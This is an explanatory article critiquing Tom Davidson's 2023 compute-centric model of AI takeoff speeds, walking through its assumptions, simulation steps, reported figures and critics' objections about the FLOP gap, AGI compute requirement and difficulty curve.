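# Critiques of the 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff speeds

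## What the 2023 model computes and what it reported

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of AI progress and the world economy. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to estimate how quickly AI could go from doing a modest part of people's intellectual work to doing all of it, a transition that researchers call AI takeoff. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated a median takeoff length of about three years. Critics have since disputed many of the assumptions behind that estimate.

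In a short takeoff, developers have little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Governments get fewer early warnings, and a single company or state can more easily pull ahead of the rest.

Forecasts based on computing power predate the 2023 model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early ones by comparing computers with the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, usually called Bio Anchors, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it. Its median date was around 2050.

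Davidson kept the approach of Cotra's Bio Anchors report but changed two things. Bio Anchors extrapolated steady exponential improvement in chips and algorithms, whereas in Davidson's model the improvement depends on research spending. His model also lets AI systems below human level do some of the work, including some AI research. The second change makes it possible to discuss takeoff, because it adds intermediate stages between today's AI and human-level AI.

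The work came out in stages, which explains some of the conflicting figures in circulation. Davidson released a draft on 23 January 2023 and set out its main lessons in a forum post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. It was still a draft when he presented it in March at the research organisation GovAI (event page, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). Open Philanthropy published the report on 27 June. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where visitors can change the inputs, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

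### The question and its terms

Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that a person does with the brain, or could in principle do remotely. The full-length text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of a plumber, for whom looking at the leak, working out its cause and choosing what to do next are all cognitive tasks, and only the physical labour is excluded. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

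AI can "readily" do a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organisation that prioritised them could finish within a year. This excludes tasks that AI could do only after a long reorganisation of the firm.

Davidson also separates performing a task from automating it. AI counts as performing a task once a single copy can do it. It can automate the task only when there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does that work. In most runs this distinction changes the result by less than a year, because computing power for running AI is rarely scarce in the simulation. Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together.

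Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point for measuring takeoff. One isolated success, such as automated driving, could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so AI that could take over a fifth of that work could add about $10 trillion a year.

The model measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not firms and regulators have let AI do it. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, which depends on actual use. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guessed that capabilities takeoff would take about three years. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, if developers manage to align AI, meaning that it pursues the goals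 they intend. Slow adoption in offices and hospitals would therefore not by itself refute the three-year figure.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and training a large AI system takes an enormous number of them. Better algorithms need fewer FLOPs to achieve the same result, so Davidson measures effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms in 2025 are ten times as efficient as those in 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten.

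The AGI training requirement is the effective compute that would be enough to train AGI. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP, a 1 followed by 36 zeros. He took Cotra's median of 1e35 FLOP for a slightly easier target and multiplied it by ten. The largest training run at the time of his draft had used about 3e24 FLOP.

The last quantity is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the training compute needed for AI to perform 100% of tasks and that needed for 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about one to eight orders plausible. He draws on evidence from machine learning and brain sizes, which he calls weak. Takeoff speed depends on the size of this gap and on how fast effective compute grows while AI developers cross it.

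### One step of the simulation

The simulation moves forward in time steps and repeats the same calculation at each. It begins with the largest training run of the moment, whose size is a product of three numbers:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. If spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, effective compute grows at 110% a year, or about half an order of magnitude.

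The size of the run then determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson uses a difficulty curve that assigns an amount of effective compute to every percentage of automation. With his best guesses, a run of 1e32 is enough to automate 20% of tasks and a run of 1e36 is enough to automate all of them. He sets the thresholds somewhat lower for AI and chip research than for the economy at large, so by the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it may have automated, say, 40% of the research that improves AI.

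Next the simulation calculates how much the world produces with this mixture of people and machines. It uses three production functions (formulas that calculate output from inputs), one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to each as capital (machines and buildings), human labour, effective compute for running AI, the current level of automation, and a general productivity term. Labour and general productivity follow paths set in advance, while capital, compute and automation depend on the previous step.

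As a simplified case, suppose AI takes over half of all tasks in one of these functions. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the human effort and output doubles. AI can also run far more copies than there were workers, but the tasks humans still do limit how much this extra labour raises output. The substitution parameter sets that limit. With Davidson's best guess for it, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most another factor of four, so the total gain in this example is between twofold and eightfold. The same logic applies to research, with "progress per year" in place of output.

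In the full version of Davidson's model, a fixed share of tasks requires machines and equipment rather than people or AI. In software research, these tasks require physical compute for experiments instead. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold.

For the last part of the step, in which research improves technology, Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model from economics. In this model, improvements get harder to find, so technology keeps improving at the same pace only if research effort keeps growing. From historical data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. His estimate for software is about 1.25, based on less reliable data. The better chips and algorithms, funded by a larger economy,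 are used in the next training run. That run automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, break this loop into three. AI that automates more tasks leads to better AI by attracting more investment, by speeding up chip research and so making computation cheaper, and by improving algorithms directly, which requires no new factories.

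Human investment also grows faster after what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point when companies and governments recognise how much advanced AI is worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, equivalent to about $3 trillion a year. The labour and capital that people put into hardware research grow at about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% after it. Growth in human labour for software research rises from 20% to 25% a year. World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

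That last item has an outsized effect on short takeoffs, because a developer can raise its share of existing chips much faster than anyone can build new ones, until the share hits the cap. Hardware research responds more slowly. If annual spending suddenly starts growing at 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth, because the new spending is at first small compared with the total already spent.

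### From eight years to three

Davidson reached his estimate through a series of increasingly elaborate calculations and published the intermediate answers, which are the best guide to what most affects the estimate.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Toy calculation, no AI automation | about 8 years |
| Full model, no AI automation | about 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | about 5 years |
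| Median of the Monte Carlo analysis | about 3 years |

The toy calculation starts from a gap of four orders of magnitude. Raising the largest training run's share of the world's chips covers one of them. Better algorithms, cheaper computation and more total spending together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the other three take seven and a half years, or roughly eight. The average speed over the whole gap is about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson describes this as the takeoff we would see if developers built and demonstrated the systems but never put them to work. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives two to three years, because the one-off gain from chip share covers half the gap.

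Takeoff lasts 12 years in the full model, longer than in the toy version, because the full model treats human investment more carefully and adds complications. These include a delay between hardware research and the chips that use it, a distinction between the stock of chips and each year's production, and a penalty for putting many researchers on a problem at once.

Adding AI automation then shortens takeoff from 12 years to five, a speed-up of about two and a half times and the largest change on the ladder. A footnote to the report reproduces this speed-up with a short calculation. In it, *x* falls from 1 to 0 as AI crosses the gap, and can be read as the share of tasks that people still do. Without automation, *x* falls at a constant speed of 1, so the final stretch of length *f* takes *f* units of time. With automation, the speed is 1/*x*, so progress quickens as less is left for people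 to do, and the same stretch takes *f*²/2. The ratio of the two times is 2/*f*. Takeoff starts with 80% of tasks still to go, so *f* is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. Davidson calls the match with the simulation striking. It suggests that the speed-up depends a good deal on people moving to whatever AI can't yet do, and much less on the details of the economics.

The final step, from five years to three, involved no change to the best guesses for the model's inputs. Davidson had so far used a single best guess for each input. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeated the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Two things shortened the median. First, some draws combined a low AGI training requirement with a wide gap, which would mean that AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy. Since it clearly could not, the analysis replaced those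 draws, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened takeoff by about a year. Second, many draws made AI research much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already speeding up its own development at the start of the takeoff period. This removed the other year.

In his slides, Davidson also gets three years from a different calculation. He estimates that effective compute in the largest runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade: 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms. During takeoff he expects spending growth to slow to 0.3 and the other two to double, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes a little under three years. His aggressive case, a gap of one order crossed at two a year, lasts six months, and his conservative case, eight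 orders at half an order a year, lasts 16 years. The calculation is a useful check on the arithmetic but weak independent support, because the assumed doubling in the pace of hardware and algorithms is itself a judgement about what AI automation will do.

### The spread of the results

Estimates of takeoff length range widely around the median. The table gives the length in years at five percentiles, first from the Monte Carlo analysis and then from Davidson's own estimates, which allow for what the model leaves out.

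| | 10th | 20th | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, AI research tasks only | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's beliefs, whole economy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Davidson's beliefs, AI research tasks only | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

The Monte Carlo lengths are conditional on full automation by 2100, and "AI research" covers both software and hardware. Takeoff is slower for research tasks, even though Davidson thinks they are easier to automate, because the two intervals start at different points. When AI reaches 20% of the whole economy, it has typically already automated much of AI research, which shortens the rest of the takeoff. The interval for research tasks starts when AI has automated only 20% of them, so it isn't shortened in this way.

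Davidson adjusted the distribution by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump abruptly in a way that a smooth curve cannot represent. He also lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30% to allow for the time it takes to gather data, deploy systems and move people to new work. These changes barely move the median, but they widen the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 0.8 to 12.5 years to 0.3 to 20 years. Citing only "three years" as Davidson's view therefore leaves out much of his uncertainty.

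Very short takeoffs in the simulation tend to occur when AGI is easy to train. A low training requirement limits the gap, which cannot exceed the distance from today's systems to AGI. Takeoff also begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so runs can expand quickly. When Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 instead of 1e36, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

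In the model, if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner even though takeoff lasts longer. This is because the 20% mark sits at a lower level of compute, so AI starts to help with research earlier. When Davidson varied the gap in this way, each two years taken off the length of takeoff delayed full automation by about three years.

For readers who find the 20% starting point artificial, the report also gives doubling times for the years before full automation. In the median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years and world output every 21 years when AI is ten years from being able to automate everything. These doubling times fall to 1.2 and 2.4 years two years before full automation, and to 0.2 and 0.7 years one year before. Davidson thinks the growth rates for output are too high because the model has no delay between inventing an AI system and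 using it. The measured interval ends at AGI, but he guesses that AI far beyond human ability would follow within a year.

### Why other figures circulate

The June report gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years and a median date of 2043 for full automation. Both figures come from the main Monte Carlo analysis, which draws the AGI training requirement from a slightly modified version of Cotra's distribution. In the same report, the single run with best-guess inputs gives five years and 2044, and the set of simulations with the lower training requirement gives 1.7 years and late 2033.

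*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on Epoch AI's website, reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, also from a Monte Carlo analysis and conditional on AGI before 2100. The later date is probably due to a difference in versions. Epoch AI said when it launched the site that it was still actively developing the model, and its announcement gives the training requirement in FLOP with 2022 algorithms, while the June report uses 2020 algorithms. The condition cannot explain the later date, because leaving out runs in which AGI comes after 2100, or never, would make the median earlier.

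Critics have also quoted a takeoff of about 3.5 years with AGI in 2040. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of the model, also gives around 2040 as the original forecast for full automation. That date probably comes from the best-guess setting of the interactive site. The best-guess scenario in the June report ends in 2044, but Davidson adds that timelines shorten by about five years, which would mean about 2039, once the simulation lets developers make up for a smaller training run by running the trained system for longer on each task. The 3.5 years could be the length of takeoff in that same run, or Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 rounded down.

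There are smaller mismatches too. The report's main text puts wake-up at 6% of tasks, while a footnote says 3%. One passage gives the 90th percentile of takeoff length as 11 years, but the results table gives 12.5. The January post weights tasks by their value in 2022, while the June report uses their value in 2020. These look like remnants of earlier drafts.

These differences don't change the argument much, because the gap between 2.9 and 3.6 years is small compared with a range that runs from under one year to more than 12. But anyone testing an objection by changing an input needs a baseline from the same version and settings. A critic who changes one number on the interactive site and compares the result with the report's 2.9 years is comparing a single run with the median of thousands.

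### The order of the tests

The model has 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a June 2023 explanatory essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Only a few of them have much effect on the length of takeoff, and most of the disputes are about those few.

The tests below start with the difficulty curve because it determines how far apart 20% and 100% automation are and when AI starts to help. The substitution parameter is next because it determines how much AI can add while people still do the remaining tasks, which affects the step from 12 years to five. The penalty for parallel research and the returns to research follow because they determine how much progress the extra labour produces. The report then examines the trade-off between training compute and thinking time. All of these parts of the model assume that a single quantity, effective compute,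 can represent all progress in AI, and the report tests that assumption separately. It then uses events since 2023 to check the assumed spending and the delays the model leaves out. After that, it covers how far the three-year estimate depends on its inputs taken together, and how it compares with the models other researchers have built since.

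## Testing the assumed difficulty of early and late tasks

Davidson sets his difficulty curve with two inputs, the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. A formula fills in the rest of the curve, including the part below 20% where wake-up occurs. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he ranks the gap second only to the requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

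The three-year estimate depends considerably on the size of the gap, since each added order of magnitude lengthens takeoff by roughly a year to a year and a half. After the one-off gain from chip share, each further order of magnitude takes about two and a half years with human investment alone and about one year with AI automation. The Monte Carlo analysis suggests a slightly larger effect than one year per order of magnitude, because lowering the median gap by 0.7 orders shortened takeoff by about a year.

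### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

Davidson had no direct measurement of the gap, so he began by estimating its limits. His compute requirement for AGI is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022, which used about 3e24 FLOP, and the gap must be smaller than that. He also judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 1e27 FLOP, would still not produce AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, which lowers the upper limit to nine orders of magnitude.

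An extrapolation from revenue lowers it further. AI's economic value seemed to double about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. Suppose the systems of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, which is about 1% of the value of cognitive work. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so about four more orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark above 3e28 and the gap below 7.5 orders. (Open Philanthropy's summary gives 7.5 as the distance from the 3e24 run itself, which looks like a slip.)

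The most direct evidence concerns how much more training some tasks need than others. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how larger versions of OpenAI's GPT language models would score on a range of standard tests (benchmarks). In his projections, the first test to pass a score of 90% does so with four to five orders of magnitude less compute than the last. Davidson cut this gap to three orders of magnitude, mainly because newer training methods get more out of each FLOP. He then added two orders because paid work is much more varied than tests that researchers had picked to be suitably hard for language models.

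He also compared DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), with OpenAI's language model GPT-1, which had 117 million. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and error). This took about 2e23 FLOP, while training GPT-1 took about 1e19, a difference of four orders of magnitude. If language models can automate some jobs while others need reinforcement learning at a similar size, the gap between the two kinds of job is probably wider than four orders of magnitude.

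Estimates based on progress within one field were similar or lower. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. From his experience with both models, Davidson guessed that AI would need two more improvements of that size to go from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them. That would take five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or four with more efficient training. In the board game Go, the best player is about 2,800 Elo rating points above an intermediate amateur, and each doubling of training compute gained DeepMind's AlphaGo 300 to 700 points. Closing that gap would therefore take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

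The lowest estimates of the gap come from comparing brain sizes. Davidson concluded from several papers that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from 45 to 155. He thought that this would roughly cover the range from less than a fifth of economic tasks to all of them. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, its training takes 100 times the compute, which implies a gap of two orders of magnitude. But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so one order might be enough. Comparisons with animals give a wider range. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, which suggests one or two orders. The comparison with rats gives four to six, assuming that rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of our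 cognitive work.

Horizon length, a concept from Cotra's Bio Anchors report, is roughly how much work a model has to do before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If training on ten-second tasks is enough to automate a fifth of the economy but AGI needs training on month-long tasks, each training example for AGI takes about five orders of magnitude more compute.

Davidson's last argument supports a smaller gap, but he doesn't put a number on it. Jobs consist of many connected subtasks, and handing only some of them to AI can take more effort than it saves. He imagines 100 basic tasks, with every job needing 90 of them, and supposes that AI is useful in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then contribute almost nothing until it was close to doing everything.

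The full report gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between fields | above 3, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one field | above 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | above 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | best guess 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
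| Barriers to partial automation | smaller | 4 |

The weighted average of the five numerical rows is about 4.2, though Davidson doesn't say that he calculated it. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he explains his choice of four orders of magnitude by arguing against smaller and larger gaps. A gap below two would not fit how slowly AI had improved with added compute, or the likelihood that AI is far better suited to some tasks than others. A gap much above five would not fit how quickly intelligence seems to rise with brain size.

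### The objection to averaging

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer thought that Davidson's partial reliance on the distance between weak and strong Go players was a problem of high severity. The gap is about how much harder some tasks are than others for AI, which has little to do with that distance. The distance can be too large, because only the very best players make a living from Go, and because practice and motivation also separate the weak from the strong. It can also be far too small, because it leaves out the differences between Go and everything else, and AI had already passed the whole human range in some fields when it had barely entered it in others.

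The reviewer proposed thinking of intellectual work as a landscape, an image from Hans Moravec. Each region's area represents the market value of the work, and its height represents how hard the work is for AI compared with people. As AI improves, the water rises. The size of the gap then depends on the heights of the land, and the most relevant evidence comes from comparing regions.

IQ captures one source of difficulty, since more demanding work tends to require a higher score. People with an IQ of 85, for example, probably can't earn money at Go, but they can earn it at other things. But machines also struggle with some things that people find easy, so AI must improve more than the IQ comparison implies. The reviewer therefore treats that comparison as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one.

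Averaging lower bounds makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five. The average, 3.5, contradicts the second argument.

The reviewer also doubted a step in the brain calculation. Across species, animals with more neurons in the cortex seem to spend longer learning. For example, cats take about two weeks to reach one stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while human infants take about eight months. But the reviewer knew of no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more experience than other people. Without such evidence, the IQ comparison supports a gap of only one order of magnitude, which makes it even less informative as a lower bound.

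Davidson seems to have accepted part of the criticism. The reviewer had complained about a table that gave a single figure of about four orders of magnitude. *Takeoff speeds report* lists lower bounds separately from best guesses and includes Moravec's landscape. Davidson also warns that the comparisons within one field and between brains underestimate the gap. But he kept both kinds of evidence and gave them substantial weight, and his overall estimate is still between the high and low figures.

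The reviewer is right about the logic of lower bounds, but it doesn't follow that the largest figure in the table is the right one to use. The figure for horizon length holds only if AGI needs much longer training tasks than AI at the 20% mark does, and Davidson doubted that premise and gave the argument a low weight. The reviewer also measures the gap between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks, while Davidson starts from the point where AI can already do a fifth of the tasks. The reviewer suggests that the extra compute for reinforcement learning could come on top of the spread among language tasks, for a total of more than eight orders of magnitude. That total runs from the easiest language task to the hardest reinforcement-learning task, so some of it lies below the 20% mark.

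A fair way to apply the objection is to drop the comparisons within one field and use the brain comparisons only as minimums. The estimate then rests mainly on differences between fields, from which Davidson's own best guess is five orders of magnitude. By the rule of thumb above, this would make takeoff a year or so longer than he estimated. Barriers to partial automation could bring the estimate of the gap back down, although the reviewer questioned that adjustment too. A lasting delay between developing a technology and deploying it prevents runaway growth, whereas a narrow gap makes it easier, so narrowing the gap is a poor way to represent the delay.

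If AI research is among the easier tasks to automate, AI starts to speed up its own development early and takeoff is shorter. The reviewer saw reasons to expect this, since computers can often check code automatically, benchmarks make progress in machine learning measurable, and the work involves little physical labour. On the other hand, research takes deep understanding and creativity. Davidson's model already accounts for some of the advantage by setting lower thresholds for research tasks.

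Overall, the reviewer expected a somewhat slower takeoff if a model like Davidson's applied, but also saw a good chance that algorithmic tricks the model can't represent would make takeoff much faster.

### How much compute AGI requires

Other critics thought Davidson had set the AGI training requirement far too high, and a lower requirement would make takeoff shorter. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped Davidson explain the model, used a median of 3e29 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude below Davidson's 1e36. He had earlier gone through Cotra's Bio Anchors spreadsheet and found that the training requirement accounted for more of their disagreement about dates than any other quantity.

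With his own inputs, Kokotajlo got a path on which AI automates 4% of the tasks in AI research in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress by mid-2028. This was close to his prediction in a story written almost two years before the model came out. The agreement is weak evidence that the path is right, because he had written the story with the same requirement of 3e29 in mind.

A commenter on Davidson's January post believed that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33, centred on 1e31. Davidson's median lies well outside that range, but the range was the commenter's personal impression and was not based on a survey. The commenter also thought that funders were treating the weights in Bio Anchors as a justified default, when they were an arbitrary choice that recent progress should have changed.

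The discussion then turned to who was more likely to be biased. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety, which could pull researchers' estimates down. Kokotajlo agreed that this happens but thought that the wish to appear sober and sceptical pushes most other people more strongly the other way. He preferred to argue about specific cases, and had asked whether particular systems built with 12 orders of magnitude more compute would amount to AGI, and whether a version with six extra orders would be much less likely to work. That is a better way to make progress than comparing two groups' opinions, though it still depends on judgement about systems that don't exist.

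The brain-based reasoning behind Davidson's figure is also open to doubt. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer says it would not be surprising if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has. Systems at the time were within a factor of ten of that size.

The compute required for AGI limits the gap between the 20% mark and AGI. If AGI takes 3e29 FLOP and the 20% mark is no lower than 1e27, the point below which Davidson didn't want to put it, the gap is at most about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo used two. Davidson's best guess for the gap also grows with the requirement, from two or three orders of magnitude at 1e30 FLOP to five or six at 1e38 or more. Someone who accepts both the reviewer's case for a wider gap and Kokotajlo's case for easier AGI can't simply add the two changes together, because a low requirement leaves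 no room for a wide gap unless AI at the 20% mark already exists.

Lowering the requirement affects takeoff speed more than the reviewer's correction does. In Davidson's Monte Carlo runs, a requirement near 1e31, the middle of the commenter's range, shortened the median takeoff by more than a year. He also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 1e38. Neither side had evidence in 2023 that could settle the matter. Kokotajlo's figure is easier to test, because developers would reach 3e29 long before 1e36.

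### The shape of the curve below 20%

Even with agreed values for the requirement and the gap, the model still needs a threshold for every other share of tasks. One critic read the source code to find out how it sets them. The code calls the training requirement *top* and defines a quantity called *unit* as the seventh root of the gap:

unit = gap^(1/7)

It then divides *top* by different powers of *unit* to get the compute for each share of tasks, and interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale. With Davidson's best guesses, *unit* is about 3.7.

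The table gives the thresholds as powers of ten, so 32 stands for 1e32 FLOP. The third column uses Davidson's best guesses. The fourth raises the requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, which leaves the 20% threshold unchanged. The last column applies the same change to the critic's rewritten version of the curve.

| Share of tasks | Rule in the code | Best guesses | Harder AGI, original curve | Harder AGI, rewritten curve |
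|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | top/unit^4 | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20% | top/unit^7 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | top/unit^8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | top/unit^9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 0% | top/unit^10.5 | 30 | 28.5 | 30 |

In the original curve, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier, because the stretch from 0% to 20% is always half as long, in orders of magnitude, as the stretch from 20% to 100%. If the 20% mark stays fixed and the upper stretch grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, the lower stretch must grow from two to 3.5, which lowers the 0% mark by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

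The change also affects investment. Wake-up occurs at 6% of tasks, and interpolating between the 5% and 10% rows gives a roughly tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach it. When the critic ran this case, wake-up came about 2.5 years earlier. So a user who becomes more pessimistic about the last tasks, without changing their view of the first ones, gets an earlier investment boom.

The effect can outweigh an increase in the difficulty of both milestones. Starting from Kokotajlo's inputs, the critic raised the requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 and the gap from 100 to 100,000. This raises the 20% threshold from 3e27 to 1e28, so early and late automation both look harder. But the 6% threshold falls by about half an order of magnitude, and wake-up again comes sooner.

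Davidson had partly explained the curve's shape in *Takeoff speeds report*. He wanted each order of magnitude of training to unlock more tasks than the one before, because recent increases in compute seemed to have unlocked very few. He also said he didn't believe the curve's proportions. His best guess was that the distance from about 1% to 20% of tasks is at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes the first distance about half the second.

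He kept the shorter distance to avoid a contradiction. With a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the 20% mark is at 1e26. If the distance below it were also four orders of magnitude, AI would reach 1% of tasks at 1e22. Developers had already used 3e24 FLOP in a single run, so the model would have implied that AI could readily add far more than $500 billion a year to the economy, but annual AI revenue was between $10 billion and $100 billion. The shorter distance let users combine wide gaps with low requirements without getting that result.

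This is a practical reason for the shape, and it doesn't show that early tasks are really spread out that way. The shape also has a drawback in the best-guess case, where the requirement is high and the contradiction doesn't arise. The critic found that matching the curve to Davidson's stated belief makes his date for full automation a little over two years earlier.

### Two stories on two curves

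The critic rewrote the code to separate early tasks from late ones, making every threshold below 20% a fixed fraction of the 20% threshold. The 10% threshold is about 14% of the 20% threshold, the 5% threshold is about 4% of it, and the 0% threshold is 1% of it. The 50% threshold is a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds, with nearly all the weight on the 20% threshold. The critic chose these fractions to reproduce Davidson's curve at his best-guess inputs, so the two versions differ only when someone changes the inputs.

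The critic then compared them using two hypothetical changes of mind. In the first, someone still thinks larger language models will be enough for 20% of tasks but decides that the rest will need much larger runs of reinforcement learning. This is the case in the table above with three more orders of magnitude for AGI. In the second, someone decides that a model trained with about 1e32 FLOP could do 20% of tasks and that a clever technique would then take it almost immediately to 100%. The requirement for AGI falls to 1e32, and the gap shrinks to about one, meaning no extra compute is needed.

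| | Wake-up | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder late tasks, original curve | 2.5 years earlier | not reported | 8.6 years |
| Harder late tasks, rewritten curve | unchanged | not reported | 11 years |
| Algorithmic trick, original curve | 3 years later | just over 1 year earlier | just over 9 months |
| Algorithmic trick, rewritten curve | unchanged | 3.4 years earlier | about 0.1 year longer |

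The result is stranger in the second story, where AGI takes 10,000 times less compute to train but arrives only about a year sooner in the original version. With a gap of one, *unit* is also one, so all the thresholds from 0% to 100% land on 1e32. AI can do none of the tasks until it can do all of them, so there is no early automation to speed up research and no early success to attract investors. The rewritten curve keeps the early tasks where they were, and AGI arrives more than two years earlier than in the original version.

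But takeoff lasts about as long under both curves in this scenario, because both put the 20% and 100% thresholds in the same place. The remaining months are probably the time developers need to get enough computing power to replace all the workers with copies of the AI.

The first scenario shows a larger difference in takeoff length, 2.4 years, but the thresholds below 20% may not account for all of it. The rewritten curve also raises the 50% threshold from 10^35 to about 10^36.7, so AI needs about 50 times more compute before it can do half of all tasks, and it helps less with research during most of takeoff. A cleaner test would have changed only the lower half of Davidson's curve. The critic's experiment clearly shows that the hidden rule can shift the date of wake-up by years, and in the second scenario the date of AGI too, but it is weaker evidence that the rule distorts the length of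 takeoff.

Davidson, who commented on the critique before it was published, replied that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, then other things being equal, tasks below 20% are probably closer together as well. On this view, some link between the two ranges is reasonable, and the rewritten curve removes it entirely. For instance, if one technique could take AI from 20% to 100%, the tasks below 20% might also have more in common than people had thought.

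The critic accepted this as a drawback of the new curve. But a separate input for the gap above 20% makes sense only if tasks can be more tightly bunched in one part of the range than in another, and users can't express that in the original code. The critic also conceded that they had given no reason to prefer the rewritten version. They wrote it to expose an assumption that users could easily miss, as part of a wider argument about when a model's results count as evidence. Anyone who changes the requirement or the gap on the interactive site should check whether the date of wake-up has also moved, because part of the change in the results may come from early tasks they hadn't changed their views on.

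## Testing the assumption about substitution between tasks

The difficulty curve determines when AI can take over each task. AI's contribution to research and the economy then depends on how much the tasks still done by people slow down the rest. An AI company with unlimited help writing code might still have to wait for people to choose which ideas to test.

Davidson's model represents substitution between tasks with the parameter ρ, and his best guess for it is −0.5. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he varies one input at a time and ranks the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The ρ for AI research ranks only sixth. This is a little surprising because so many objections to fast takeoff are about bottlenecks, but the formula helps explain it.

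### How scarce work limits output

Suppose a project consists of many equally important tasks, and each gets an amount of work *y*. The model combines them with what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

output = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

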